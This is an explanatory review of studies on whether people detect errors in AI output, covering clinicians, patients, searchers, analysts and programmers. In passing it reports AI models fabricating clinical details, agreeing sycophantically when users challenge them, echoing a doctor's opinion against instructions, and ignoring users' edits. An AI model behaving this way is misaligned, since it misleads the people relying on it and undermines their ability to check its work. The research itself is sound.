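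Doctors offered ChatGPT advice that contained errors in some cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with errors. This figure doesn't measure how often doctors detected errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports, and those who never looked at the advice could not be misled by it.

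The trial also had no group working without AI, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap between the groups came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice.

The trial also cannot show whether follow-up questions exposed the errors. It is unclear how much doctors could question the AI, because the two versions of the registration describe their access differently. In the AEA RCT Registry version, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors have access to ChatGPT-4o itself, while the copy at ClinicalTrials.Veeva mentions access to its recommendations. A better test would give all the doctors the same flawed advice and let only half of them question it.

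Having the AI reason further may not help once its first answer has misled the doctor. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved less experienced doctors' performance, but not specialists'. Biased answers removed much of this benefit, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor further analysis restored it.

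#### What doctors did with the chance to ask

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known trial of chatbot access for doctors. In late 2023, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Every doctor whose transcript survived had used the chatbot, so low uptake does not explain the result. The researchers did not plant any errors, and the scores cannot show whether doctors' questions uncovered any of the chatbot's mistakes.

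A follow-up with the same cases found a clearer benefit. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, and criticise both. Doctors could then discuss the case with it freely. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone.

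The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so much of the improvement probably came from the AI correcting the doctors rather than the doctors correcting the AI. For doctors who gave their opinion first, Everett and colleagues compared scores for the final diagnosis and next steps before and after the doctors saw the AI's answers. Scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total).

Many doctors did not use the discussion. Three of the 27 who saw the AI's opinion first and 14 of the 43 who gave their own opinion first wrote nothing beyond the required input. All 14 still changed some of their answers after reading what the AI had written. Some of the other doctors' messages were only thanks or praise, such as "Looks great, thanks!"

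In one exchange, the AI wrongly claimed that a patient had a fever, and a doctor replied that the case notes did not say so. The AI agreed, apologized and said that the recorded temperature, 99.6°F, was below the threshold for a fever. The doctor had found the mistake before replying, by comparing the claim with the notes. The AI's agreement added little evidence that the doctor was right, because language models often agree with users who challenge them, even when the users are wrong.

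The same pattern appears in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI, with general cardiologists. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. Some were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, but AMIE also described a feature on a heart scan that was not explicitly in the report. AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about a fabrication. Such questions help repair errors, but the cardiologists had to notice something wrong first. The 6.5% figure comes from their own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they missed.

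In Everett's trial, 96% of the doctors in one group and 97% in the other said that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. Their scores had also gone up, so some extra confidence was reasonable. The trial cannot show whether they were also more confident when the AI had misled them.

#### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

Judging first works differently with a chatbot, because the chatbot may see the user's judgement before it answers. The boxes on Kunar's mammograms were fixed in advance, so a student's first judgement could not change them. In Everett's trial, doctors who gave their opinion first pasted it into the chat, and the AI was supposed to reach its own view independently.

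The AI's answers overlapped more with the doctor's when it had already seen them, even though it was instructed to disregard the doctor's input. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half in which the AI went first and half in which it had seen the doctor's answers. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it went first and 48% when it had seen the doctor's answers. The overlap in recommended next steps also rose, from 24% to 52%. The analysis was not planned in advance and the sample was small, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

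When the AI agrees with a doctor, the doctor may reasonably take this as support, even though the AI has partly repeated what the doctor told it. This would raise the doctor's confidence without adding evidence and make shared mistakes harder to spot. The obvious solution is to have doctors record their opinion where the AI cannot see it. Everett and colleagues did not test this, and the order they did test made no significant difference to overall scores.

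These trials also used written cases with all the facts supplied. Most randomised evidence comes from written cases and structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), which tested an assistant that listened and made suggestions while the doctor was talking to the patient. In a live consultation, a doctor can check a doubtful suggestion by asking the patient or doing an examination, but has less time to question the AI.

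### Patients questioning a chatbot

Members of the public can ask follow-up questions as freely as doctors can, but they have much less medical knowledge for judging the answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in medical situations written by doctors. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, sending as many messages as they liked, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

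When given the full scenario on their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

The problem was partly that users left out important facts, which made the chatbots' answers worse. But a chatbot mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, so users also discarded good suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than the roughly 34% expected from picking among the chatbot's suggestions at random.

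This comes closer to measuring error detection than most of the medical trials do, but it is imperfect because users could add conditions of their own. It also cannot isolate the effect of follow-up questions, because everyone with a chatbot could ask them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations in full to see what went wrong. In some, ordinary people steered the chatbot away from a mistake. In two others, the chatbot's first answer was correct, but it added wrong information after the user supplied more details. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to raise anything else.

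All three chatbots date from 2024, and newer models make fewer medical mistakes. That should help patients directly, but it gives them less reason to look for the mistakes that remain. Some of those may be hard to notice in a single conversation. Two participants in Bean's study described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only their own answer, and the person who got the dangerous advice had no obvious reason to ask again.

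## Does searching again, filtering or asking follow-up questions expose wrong answers?

Even people who search many times can miss most of what they need. In the 1980s, two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit needed evidence from a database of just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages). They used STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing the words a user typed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how much of the relevant material their searches found.

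The lawyers wrote down what they wanted to know, and two paralegals turned each request into a query. A lawyer read the results, then either asked for another search or stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers could ask for as many revisions as they liked, and usually asked for several, but on average they had found about 20% of the relevant documents.

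Further revision made little difference. About 30% of requests went through substantial changes, and these found 23.9% of the relevant documents, not significantly more than the rest. Blair and Maron also had the lawyers run five of the searches themselves. The lawyers found 15.2% of the relevant documents and the paralegals found 10.7%, but five searches are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

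### Why another query may not reveal what is missing

The lawyers saw only the documents that their searches returned, and 79% of those were relevant, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

Many of the missing documents used unexpected words. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". To search for those phrases, the lawyers would have had to guess that someone had used them. Blair and Maron found that documents about "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours finding these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

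Revising a query could even make the problem worse. When one word returned thousands of documents, the obvious fix was to require a second word as well, which works like a filter. In Blair and Maron's example, the searcher thinks of the first word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7, so the chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The chance for the second word is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the words occur independently, requiring both reduces the chance to 0.42 × 0.30, or about 0.13. The list becomes short enough to read but leaves out more of the relevant documents.

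To estimate what the lawyers had missed, Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not returned. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have contained few relevant documents. Instead, they sampled at random from parts of the database that were likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their search results.

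Suppose a lawyer's searches find 80 relevant documents. The researchers then pick out 2,000 documents that the searches didn't retrieve, sample 200 of them, and find that 32 are relevant. The 2,000 probably contain about 320 relevant documents, so the searches found about 80 out of 400, or 20%. The true share could be lower, because the rest of the database may contain more relevant documents.

Unlike another query, a sample can reveal missing documents even if nobody can guess what words they contain. But sampling takes a lot of work. Blair and Maron's whole study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, though checking a single search would cost much less.

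Modern search tools can match meanings as well as exact words, which would help with the phrase "unfortunate situation". But users still can't see what a tool failed to find. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers food science questions using a database of facts from research papers. Users can inspect the facts behind an answer, edit the smaller questions that the AI used to search the database, and generate a new answer. Six researchers who tried it traced some problems to the evidence and used their own knowledge to spot gaps in the database. But they could not check for information that the search missed and they didn't already know.

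In an earlier version of the interface, it was easy to overlook a missing search term. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the software recognised "gout" as a search term but not "spinach". The only sign of this in the table of search terms was the missing row for spinach.

### When an AI search tool gives a wrong answer

People using ordinary search often piece together an answer from several pages, while an AI search tool can give the whole answer at once. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested how this affects people's choices when the AI is wrong. In early 2023, they asked 90 people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business, five times in a row. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that could not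 refer back to earlier questions.

The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner. The AI often got its cargo space wrong by giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
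| Rating of the search experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the fifth choice, 27 of the 51 people using AI search received wrong information, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. None of them refined their question or looked up a particular measurement after seeing the wrong answer.

All eleven people who sent the AI four or more queries received correct information and chose correctly. Splitting the question into parts may have helped them avoid the error, but they did not catch it, because they never saw it. They also chose how many queries to send, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

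Spatharioti and colleagues asked people how reliable the search results were, but not how confident they were in their choices. People rated the results as highly reliable with both tools, with almost no difference between them (p = 0.91). This suggests that people who got wrong information from the AI didn't realise it. The researchers deliberately made the fifth choice difficult for the AI, so the 47% measures how people respond to an error of this kind, not how often AI search misleads them.

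#### Giving people a reason to ask again

In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool based on GPT-3. One group saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the remaining measurements highlighted in green, and a third saw plain text.

On the difficult choice, 26% of people were correct with plain text, 53% with red highlights and 58% with both colours. Much of the improvement came from people asking follow-up questions. Among those with highlights who began by asking for a complete comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up on the difficult choice, compared with 5 of 24 on an easier one. Of 19 people who began the same way with plain text, only two asked a useful follow-up on either choice.

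Re-querying had a good chance of success in this experiment because Spatharioti and colleagues supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult choice. The first answer was likely to contain a highlighted error, and a second query could draw on the right figures. Outside an experiment, a model may assign high confidence to a wrong number or repeat it when queried again.

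### Checking an answer against its source

Both models are now very old, but people still miss errors in answers from newer ones. How many they catch depends partly on what they can check the answers against. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for checking answers that an AI had extracted from documents. The study assigned 162 people in the United States to the aids, 54 to each.

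Participants checked 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. To create these, Irons and colleagues asked the AI for plausible but incorrect answers, such as Alberta instead of Scotland as the location of a study. Participants could open a side panel containing one of the following:

- the full article, which they could search;
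- the three paragraphs that best matched the words in the answer;
- an AI-generated explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Implied detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
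| Implied false alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the first two, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, out of 100 answers, people with the AI explanation accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly, so they must have accepted about 68.7 of the 70 right answers and 17.8 of the 30 wrong ones. They flagged the other 12.2 or so wrong answers, or about 41%.

People with the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as people with the passages. Irons and colleagues found that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either other group. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or confidence, so a study that measured only those could have missed the difference between the aids.

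The implied rates give a d′ of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the AI explanation. The criterion, c, varies much more, at about 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2 in the same order. The explanation therefore seems to have made people much more reluctant to flag an answer, but had little effect on how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures are approximate because they come from group averages, and because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in the false alarm rate when that rate is as low as 2%.

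The instructions may have contributed to this reluctance. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had told the AI to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants had fairly good reason to trust what they thought was an independent check. An AI asked to look for mistakes might have helped them more.

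The choice of aid mattered most for longer answers, such as lists and summaries. People judged short answers, such as a location, about equally well with the full article, the passages or the AI explanation. They judged longer answers significantly more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation. People who had only the passages tended to reject too many longer answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain enough information to confirm them.

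People who saw the explanations also trusted the AI that gave the original answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the article and 4.3 for those with the passages. But they did not trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

Participants could not question the AI or ask for different passages, so the experiment does not directly test follow-up questions. But someone who asks a chatbot to explain its answer may well get a similar justification, and would probably do better to ask for the relevant passages and read them.

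### Changing how much each source counts

*aedFaCT* (2023) describes a fact-checking system that Nguyen and colleagues designed in 2018. The AI finds articles related to a claim, estimates whether each one supports it, and combines these estimates with each source's reputation to predict whether the claim is true. Users can change both the reputation scores and the AI's estimates for each article.

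As a simplified example, suppose two articles with reputation scores of 0.8 and 0.6 support a claim, and one with a score of 0.9 contradicts it. If the system adds the supporting scores and subtracts the opposing one, the total is 0.5 and the verdict is "true". If a user lowers the first score from 0.8 to 0.2, the total falls to −0.1 and the verdict changes to "false".

Changing a source's reputation score can show users that a verdict depends heavily on that source. But reputation is partly a matter of opinion, and someone who dislikes the verdict could keep lowering scores until it changes. Users can more easily check whether the AI has misread an article, because they can read it themselves. Neither adjusting scores nor checking the AI's reading helps if the system failed to find an important article.

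### When searching makes a false claim more convincing

People who doubt an AI's answer often look it up online, but the search results may support the mistake. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In five experiments, they measured how searching changed the share of people who believed popular news articles that professional fact-checkers had rated as true or as false or misleading. The articles were not AI outputs, but people check AI answers in much the same way.

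| Experiment | Change in belief in false articles | Change in belief in true articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some people encouraged to search, others not | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but 3 to 6 months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
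| 5. Some people required to search with Google, others not | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In the first and last experiments, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so searching seems to have made people more likely to believe articles in general. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more, which suggests that people became worse at telling true articles from false ones. However, those three had no comparison group that rated the articles twice without searching, so some people may have changed their minds because they were asked again.

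In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their answer to false.

People's search terms help explain why. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded their Google searches and results. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% when they used other words. For a false article about an "engineered famine", 63% of searches for that phrase returned an unreliable site, but none did when the search included "famine" without "engineered" before it. The lawyers using STAIRS missed documents because they didn't know what words the documents used, whereas people who copied a false article's headline found other sites that made the same false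 claim because they searched for its exact wording.

More reliable search results did not seem to help people reject false articles, though. People who saw only very reliable news sites believed the false articles about as often as people who did not search. This comparison does not rule out an effect of result quality, because people chose their own search terms and may have differed in other ways.

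*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that how people searched had more effect on their belief in false articles than whether they searched. An earlier study of students, *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), found that searching helped them confirm true stories but not identify false ones. However, 96% of their first judgements of the false stories were correct, so there was little room for improvement.

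People also tend not to look far down the search results. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), paid online workers had to find a web page to support their judgement of whether a statement was true. They considered several of the first ten results, but none chose a page ranked lower.

### How often people check without being asked

Most of these experiments asked people to search or check, so they do not show how often people would do it on their own. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who appeared not to have used the aids.

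In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, three quarters of those who answered the question about checking said they check AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do. A quarter said they compare the output with other sources, and a few said they ask another AI. More people may use these methods, since respondents described their habits in their own words and may have left some out. But people may also overstate how often they check. Some said they used to check but stopped as they came to trust the AI, and others felt that checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time.

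Many people who set out to find errors start with AI. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave 22 people AI and manual tools for checking articles that contained data. Fifteen started with the AI, while seven started by hand and then used the AI to recheck. Some participants who worked with AI or data deliberately used the AI as little as possible.

There is even less evidence about the chatbots that companies and public bodies provide, which people usually use to get something done, not to test the chatbot. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to these chatbots and found few direct studies of whether people question or verify what they are told. Only six of the 18 studies they list examined verification, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of AI tools, so there is no reliable estimate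 from this review of how often customers, patients or employees check an answer.

In the review, source links and noticeable inconsistencies tended to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, while general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. In one experiment, adding explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues think that sources make an answer easier to verify, while explanations may just make it feel complete.

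Users also may not look for correct information even when it is close at hand. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot gave misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the company responsible.

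## Do programmers and data analysts catch more errors when they can steer the AI?

People who ask an AI for code can run it and see what happens, which patients and shoppers often can't do with the answers they get. But code can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. For example, an analyst who asks for the five best-rated Nivea products may get a neat list that leaves out everything sold under Nivea's sub-brands. Steering controls could help by showing people the choices the AI made and letting them change those choices. People felt more in control with interfaces like this, but they didn't clearly catch more errors. The most promising result comes from a tool that asks people whether small tests are right.

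### Editing the AI's assumptions

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. About a third of the participants' 301 prompts steered the AI, and 19% helped them check its work. In 36 prompts, participants corrected an assumption the AI had made, often after inferring it from the code. As the conversations grew longer, participants lost track of these assumptions and asked for an undo button.

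The researchers then built two interfaces that list the AI's assumptions and let people edit them. Stepwise divides a task into small steps and shows the assumptions, then the code, for each step before moving to the next. Phasewise covers the whole task in three phases, showing assumptions about the data, then a plan, then the code. Both have a side panel where people can ask questions about the data without interrupting the main analysis. For comparison, they also built a chat interface where people can read the assumptions and code but can change them only by sending another prompt.

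Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each interface. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had made the data messy enough that the AI failed every task in all ten trial runs. In the Nivea task, it overlooked the sub-brands and misread the column of ratings. Participants knew that finding and correcting mistakes was their job. When they thought they had the right result, they told the experimenter, who gave them a hint if an error remained.

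| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed in 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Felt more in control than with chat | – | Yes (p = .004) | Yes (p = .001) |
| Found it easier to fix mistakes than with chat | – | Yes (p = .012) | Yes (p = .011) |

In 31 of the 108 attempts, people declared the task finished while an error remained. The interfaces did not differ significantly in the number of hints (p = .606), the time people took, or how successful they felt. But people found it easier to verify the AI's work with either editable interface.

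Some of their comments suggest how editing could help. One participant said they were more critical of assumptions they could edit, but would "just go with it" in the chat interface. Another noticed in Phasewise's summary of a column that some TV dramas had the genre "Unknown", which the AI had failed to filter out. Participants also ran 82 extra queries in the side panel, mostly to understand the data better.

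But people can feel more in control than they are. The AI sometimes ignored people's edits when it wrote the code, so someone who corrected an assumption could wrongly believe they had fixed the problem. One participant felt less need to check the final result after inspecting every step in Stepwise, which is sensible only if those inspections were good. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how much control people felt they had, and that future work should measure how much they actually had.

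### What eighteen people can and cannot show

There were 13 hints with chat and 8 with Stepwise, which would be a useful improvement if it were real. If each hint went to a different attempt, people stopped too early in 36% of attempts with chat and 22% with Stepwise. Treating the attempts as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points in favour of chat to 35 points in favour of Stepwise. The result is therefore consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm, but a large harm is unlikely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points, researchers would need about 165 attempts per interface instead of 36.

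The unfinished tasks make the apparent benefit more doubtful. Kazemitabaar and colleagues recorded hints only for tasks that people eventually completed, and people left more tasks unfinished with Stepwise. If every unfinished task also involved a missed error, the totals would be 14 for chat and 12 for each of the other two. This assumption is pessimistic because some people may have known about an error but run out of time to fix it.

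Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to editing, because the chat interface also lacked the side panel and column summaries. The AI's first answer was always wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people mistook correct answers for errors.

The experiment does show that people can have a lot of control and still miss errors. With the two editable interfaces, participants needed 18 hints in 72 attempts, even though they were experienced, knew they had to look for mistakes, and had an experimenter waiting for their answer.

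Dividing an analysis into clear steps might help people catch errors even if they can't edit the steps. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to list the flaws in AI-generated analyses of sales data. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed the mistake when they read an ordinary description, compared with eight of nine when the description was divided into steps. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed it.

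The alternatives may have distracted people from a simple flaw, since two participants found them too technical. But on four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups are so small that either result could be due to chance. It is clearer that people missed a lot, despite a warning on every task that the AI often makes mistakes and a bonus for the best performers. In the first survey, nobody objected when the AI looked for ways to increase sales but considered only levels of spending that the company had already tried.

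### Repairing database queries

An experiment on database queries gave people more varied kinds of help, but it measured whether they could repair errors, not whether they noticed them. Many tools translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave 26 people a series of wrong translations to fix.

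For some queries, people could only edit the SQL directly. For others, they also had one of three tools. The first explained the query step by step and had menus for changing which table or column a word referred to. The second drew a diagram of the query, and the third was a chatbot that revised the query based on their feedback.

| | Correct repairs | Average time for a correct repair | Uptake by novices | Uptake by experts |
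|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing only | 55% | 110 seconds | – | – |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds | 86% | 53% |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds | 88% | 43% |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds | 38% | 41% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = .82). Every query was wrong, so participants never had to decide whether to accept a correct one. The researchers also excluded queries that people skipped without changing them (less than 10% of the total). Some of these people had probably given up, but anyone who mistook a wrong query for a right one would also have clicked "Next". The excluded queries may therefore be the most informative about whether people notice errors.

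Experiments often contain this many errors for practical reasons. Zhou and colleagues made nine out of ten maths solutions wrong because they wanted to cover nine types of error. Including an equal number of correct solutions would have required 18 questions, and they worried that participants would get tired and stop paying attention.

In the database experiment, most participants considered the step-by-step explanation effective for finding the wrong part of a query, but half said it was not useful for fixing it. The explanation's menus let people replace one table or column with another, but not add or remove part of a query. A test that only measures repairs could easily miss an improvement in finding errors, although participants' opinions are weak evidence that there was one.

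Sixteen of the 26 participants ranked the chatbot last. It sometimes introduced new errors. When one person asked it to change a column in one part of the query, it also changed a column in another part. An expert complained that its revised queries were sometimes wrong and came with no clues for checking them. Asking an AI for a correction gives the reviewer another output to check, which may be no easier to judge than the first.

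The comparison is also harder to interpret because Ning and colleagues counted a query as direct editing if someone didn't use the help they were offered. Experts ignored the help more often than novices did, partly because they could find many errors at a glance. This would have moved some of the easiest repairs into the direct-editing group and made the help look less effective.

### Confirming or rejecting a test

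With TiCoder, a tool described by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, users answer questions about what the code should do before they see any of it. One round works as follows:

1. The user describes the function they want.
2. The AI writes several versions of the program and several tests. Each test consists of an input and the output that the AI thinks is right.
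3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the output is right.
5. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. If the user says no, it discards the programs that pass.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many programs pass each candidate test and how many fail it, then divides the smaller number by the larger. A score of 1 means that either answer from the user will eliminate half the programs, while a score of 0 means that the programs all pass or all fail.

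In an example adapted from Fakhoury and colleagues, a user wants a function that returns "true" only for two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". The AI writes three programs, A, B and C, and only program C is correct.

| Proposed test | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aa_bb" gives "true" | Passes | Fails | Fails | ½ |
| "aa_bb_cc" gives "true" | Passes | Passes | Fails | ½ |
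| "aa_bb" gives "true" | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 |

The first two tests are wrong, and program A passes both. Without feedback, TiCoder would rank A first, because it orders programs by how many tests they pass. Suppose TiCoder shows the second test to a user who wants exactly two groups of letters. When the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards A and B, so the user eliminates two faulty programs without reading them.

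Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers, who each did three tasks with a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed them five programs, four of them wrong. The second also asked them to confirm or reject two tests, while the third gave them the two test inputs and asked them to supply the outputs. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that disagreed with the answers. Participants could run the remaining code before saying which program, if any, was correct.

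| | No tests | Confirm or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluation of the code | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Cognitive load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was significant (p = .001), but the improvement to 64% was not. Cognitive load fell significantly with both kinds of test. Confidence and time did not differ significantly, so there is no sign here that people became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

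This is stronger evidence than the analysts' hints or the database repairs, because participants had to pick out a correct program as well as reject the wrong ones. Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to check, since TiCoder removed one or two wrong ones. But that would raise a random guesser's success rate only from 20% to between 25% and 33%, so it probably can't explain the whole improvement.

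It's harder to tell whether people benefited from answering the questions or only from having the tests. Participants could refer to the tests as they examined the code, while those using the first assistant had none. A fair static baseline would show everyone the same tests with the correct outputs. The researchers also chose tests that would expose at least one of the faulty programs, and an AI may not be able to write such tests for a harder task.

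#### When the user gets a test wrong

If the user in the example forgets that they want exactly two groups of letters and confirms the test with "aa_bb_cc", TiCoder discards C, the only correct program, and keeps the two faulty ones. Confirming a wrong test or rejecting a right one always removes every correct program, because correct programs fail wrong tests and pass right ones.

In one task, the function had to find the smallest whole number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 confirmed it. When people had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3, perhaps because they looked for the first gap in the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the AI had proposed 3, people might not have noticed the mistake.

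In another task, however, both of the AI's proposed tests were wrong, and everyone asked to confirm or reject them rejected both. One test treated "Hello_world" as all lowercase, which is an easy mistake to see.

A user's wrong answer can also keep later checks from catching the error. TiCoder returns the approved tests with the code, and all the remaining programs pass those tests. A user who reruns the tests will see only that the code does what they mistakenly asked for.

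More questions give the user more chances to make such a mistake. If users answer each question wrongly with probability *e*, the chance that a correct program survives *m* questions is:

(1 − *e*)^*m*

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on a large set of short programming problems, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. For one version of GPT-4, the top-ranked program was correct 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. If a real user got one answer in twenty wrong, accuracy would fall to about 77% after one question and 65% after five, which is slightly worse than asking none.

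This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every question and that users always answer. In practice, users will make more mistakes on unusual cases, which often distinguish a good program from a faulty one. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question, since skipping doesn't discard anything.

### Watching the code run

Programmers can also look for errors by checking what the code does at each line. This usually means adding commands that print the values they want to see and rerunning the code. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor called LEAP that displays these values automatically and updates them whenever the user changes the code.

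Seventeen people, mostly students, each judged two sets of five AI-generated programs. Eight had the live display, and nine had to run the code themselves. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of letters in a string and choose the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five programs handled ties correctly.

Three of the nine people without the display submitted a program with this fault without realising it was wrong. One never ran the code. Another was partly persuaded by a comment in the code about settling ties alphabetically, which the code didn't do. All eight people with the display avoided the mistake, and five of them spotted the tie by looking at the intermediate values.

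In the other task, three people without the display ran out of time before they finished judging the programs, and again nobody with the display did. The difference was not significant in either task (p = .206 for each), but the groups were so small that a significant result would have required at least five of the nine people in one group to fail and none in the other.

The six failures came from five people, because one person failed both tasks. Comparing five people out of nine with none out of eight gives a p-value of about .03. This is encouraging, but Ferdowsi and colleagues did not plan that comparison, and it combines people who accepted wrong code with people who were just too slow. People's confidence that their code was right did not differ significantly between the groups, though in the task with ties, those without the display were, if anything, more confident.

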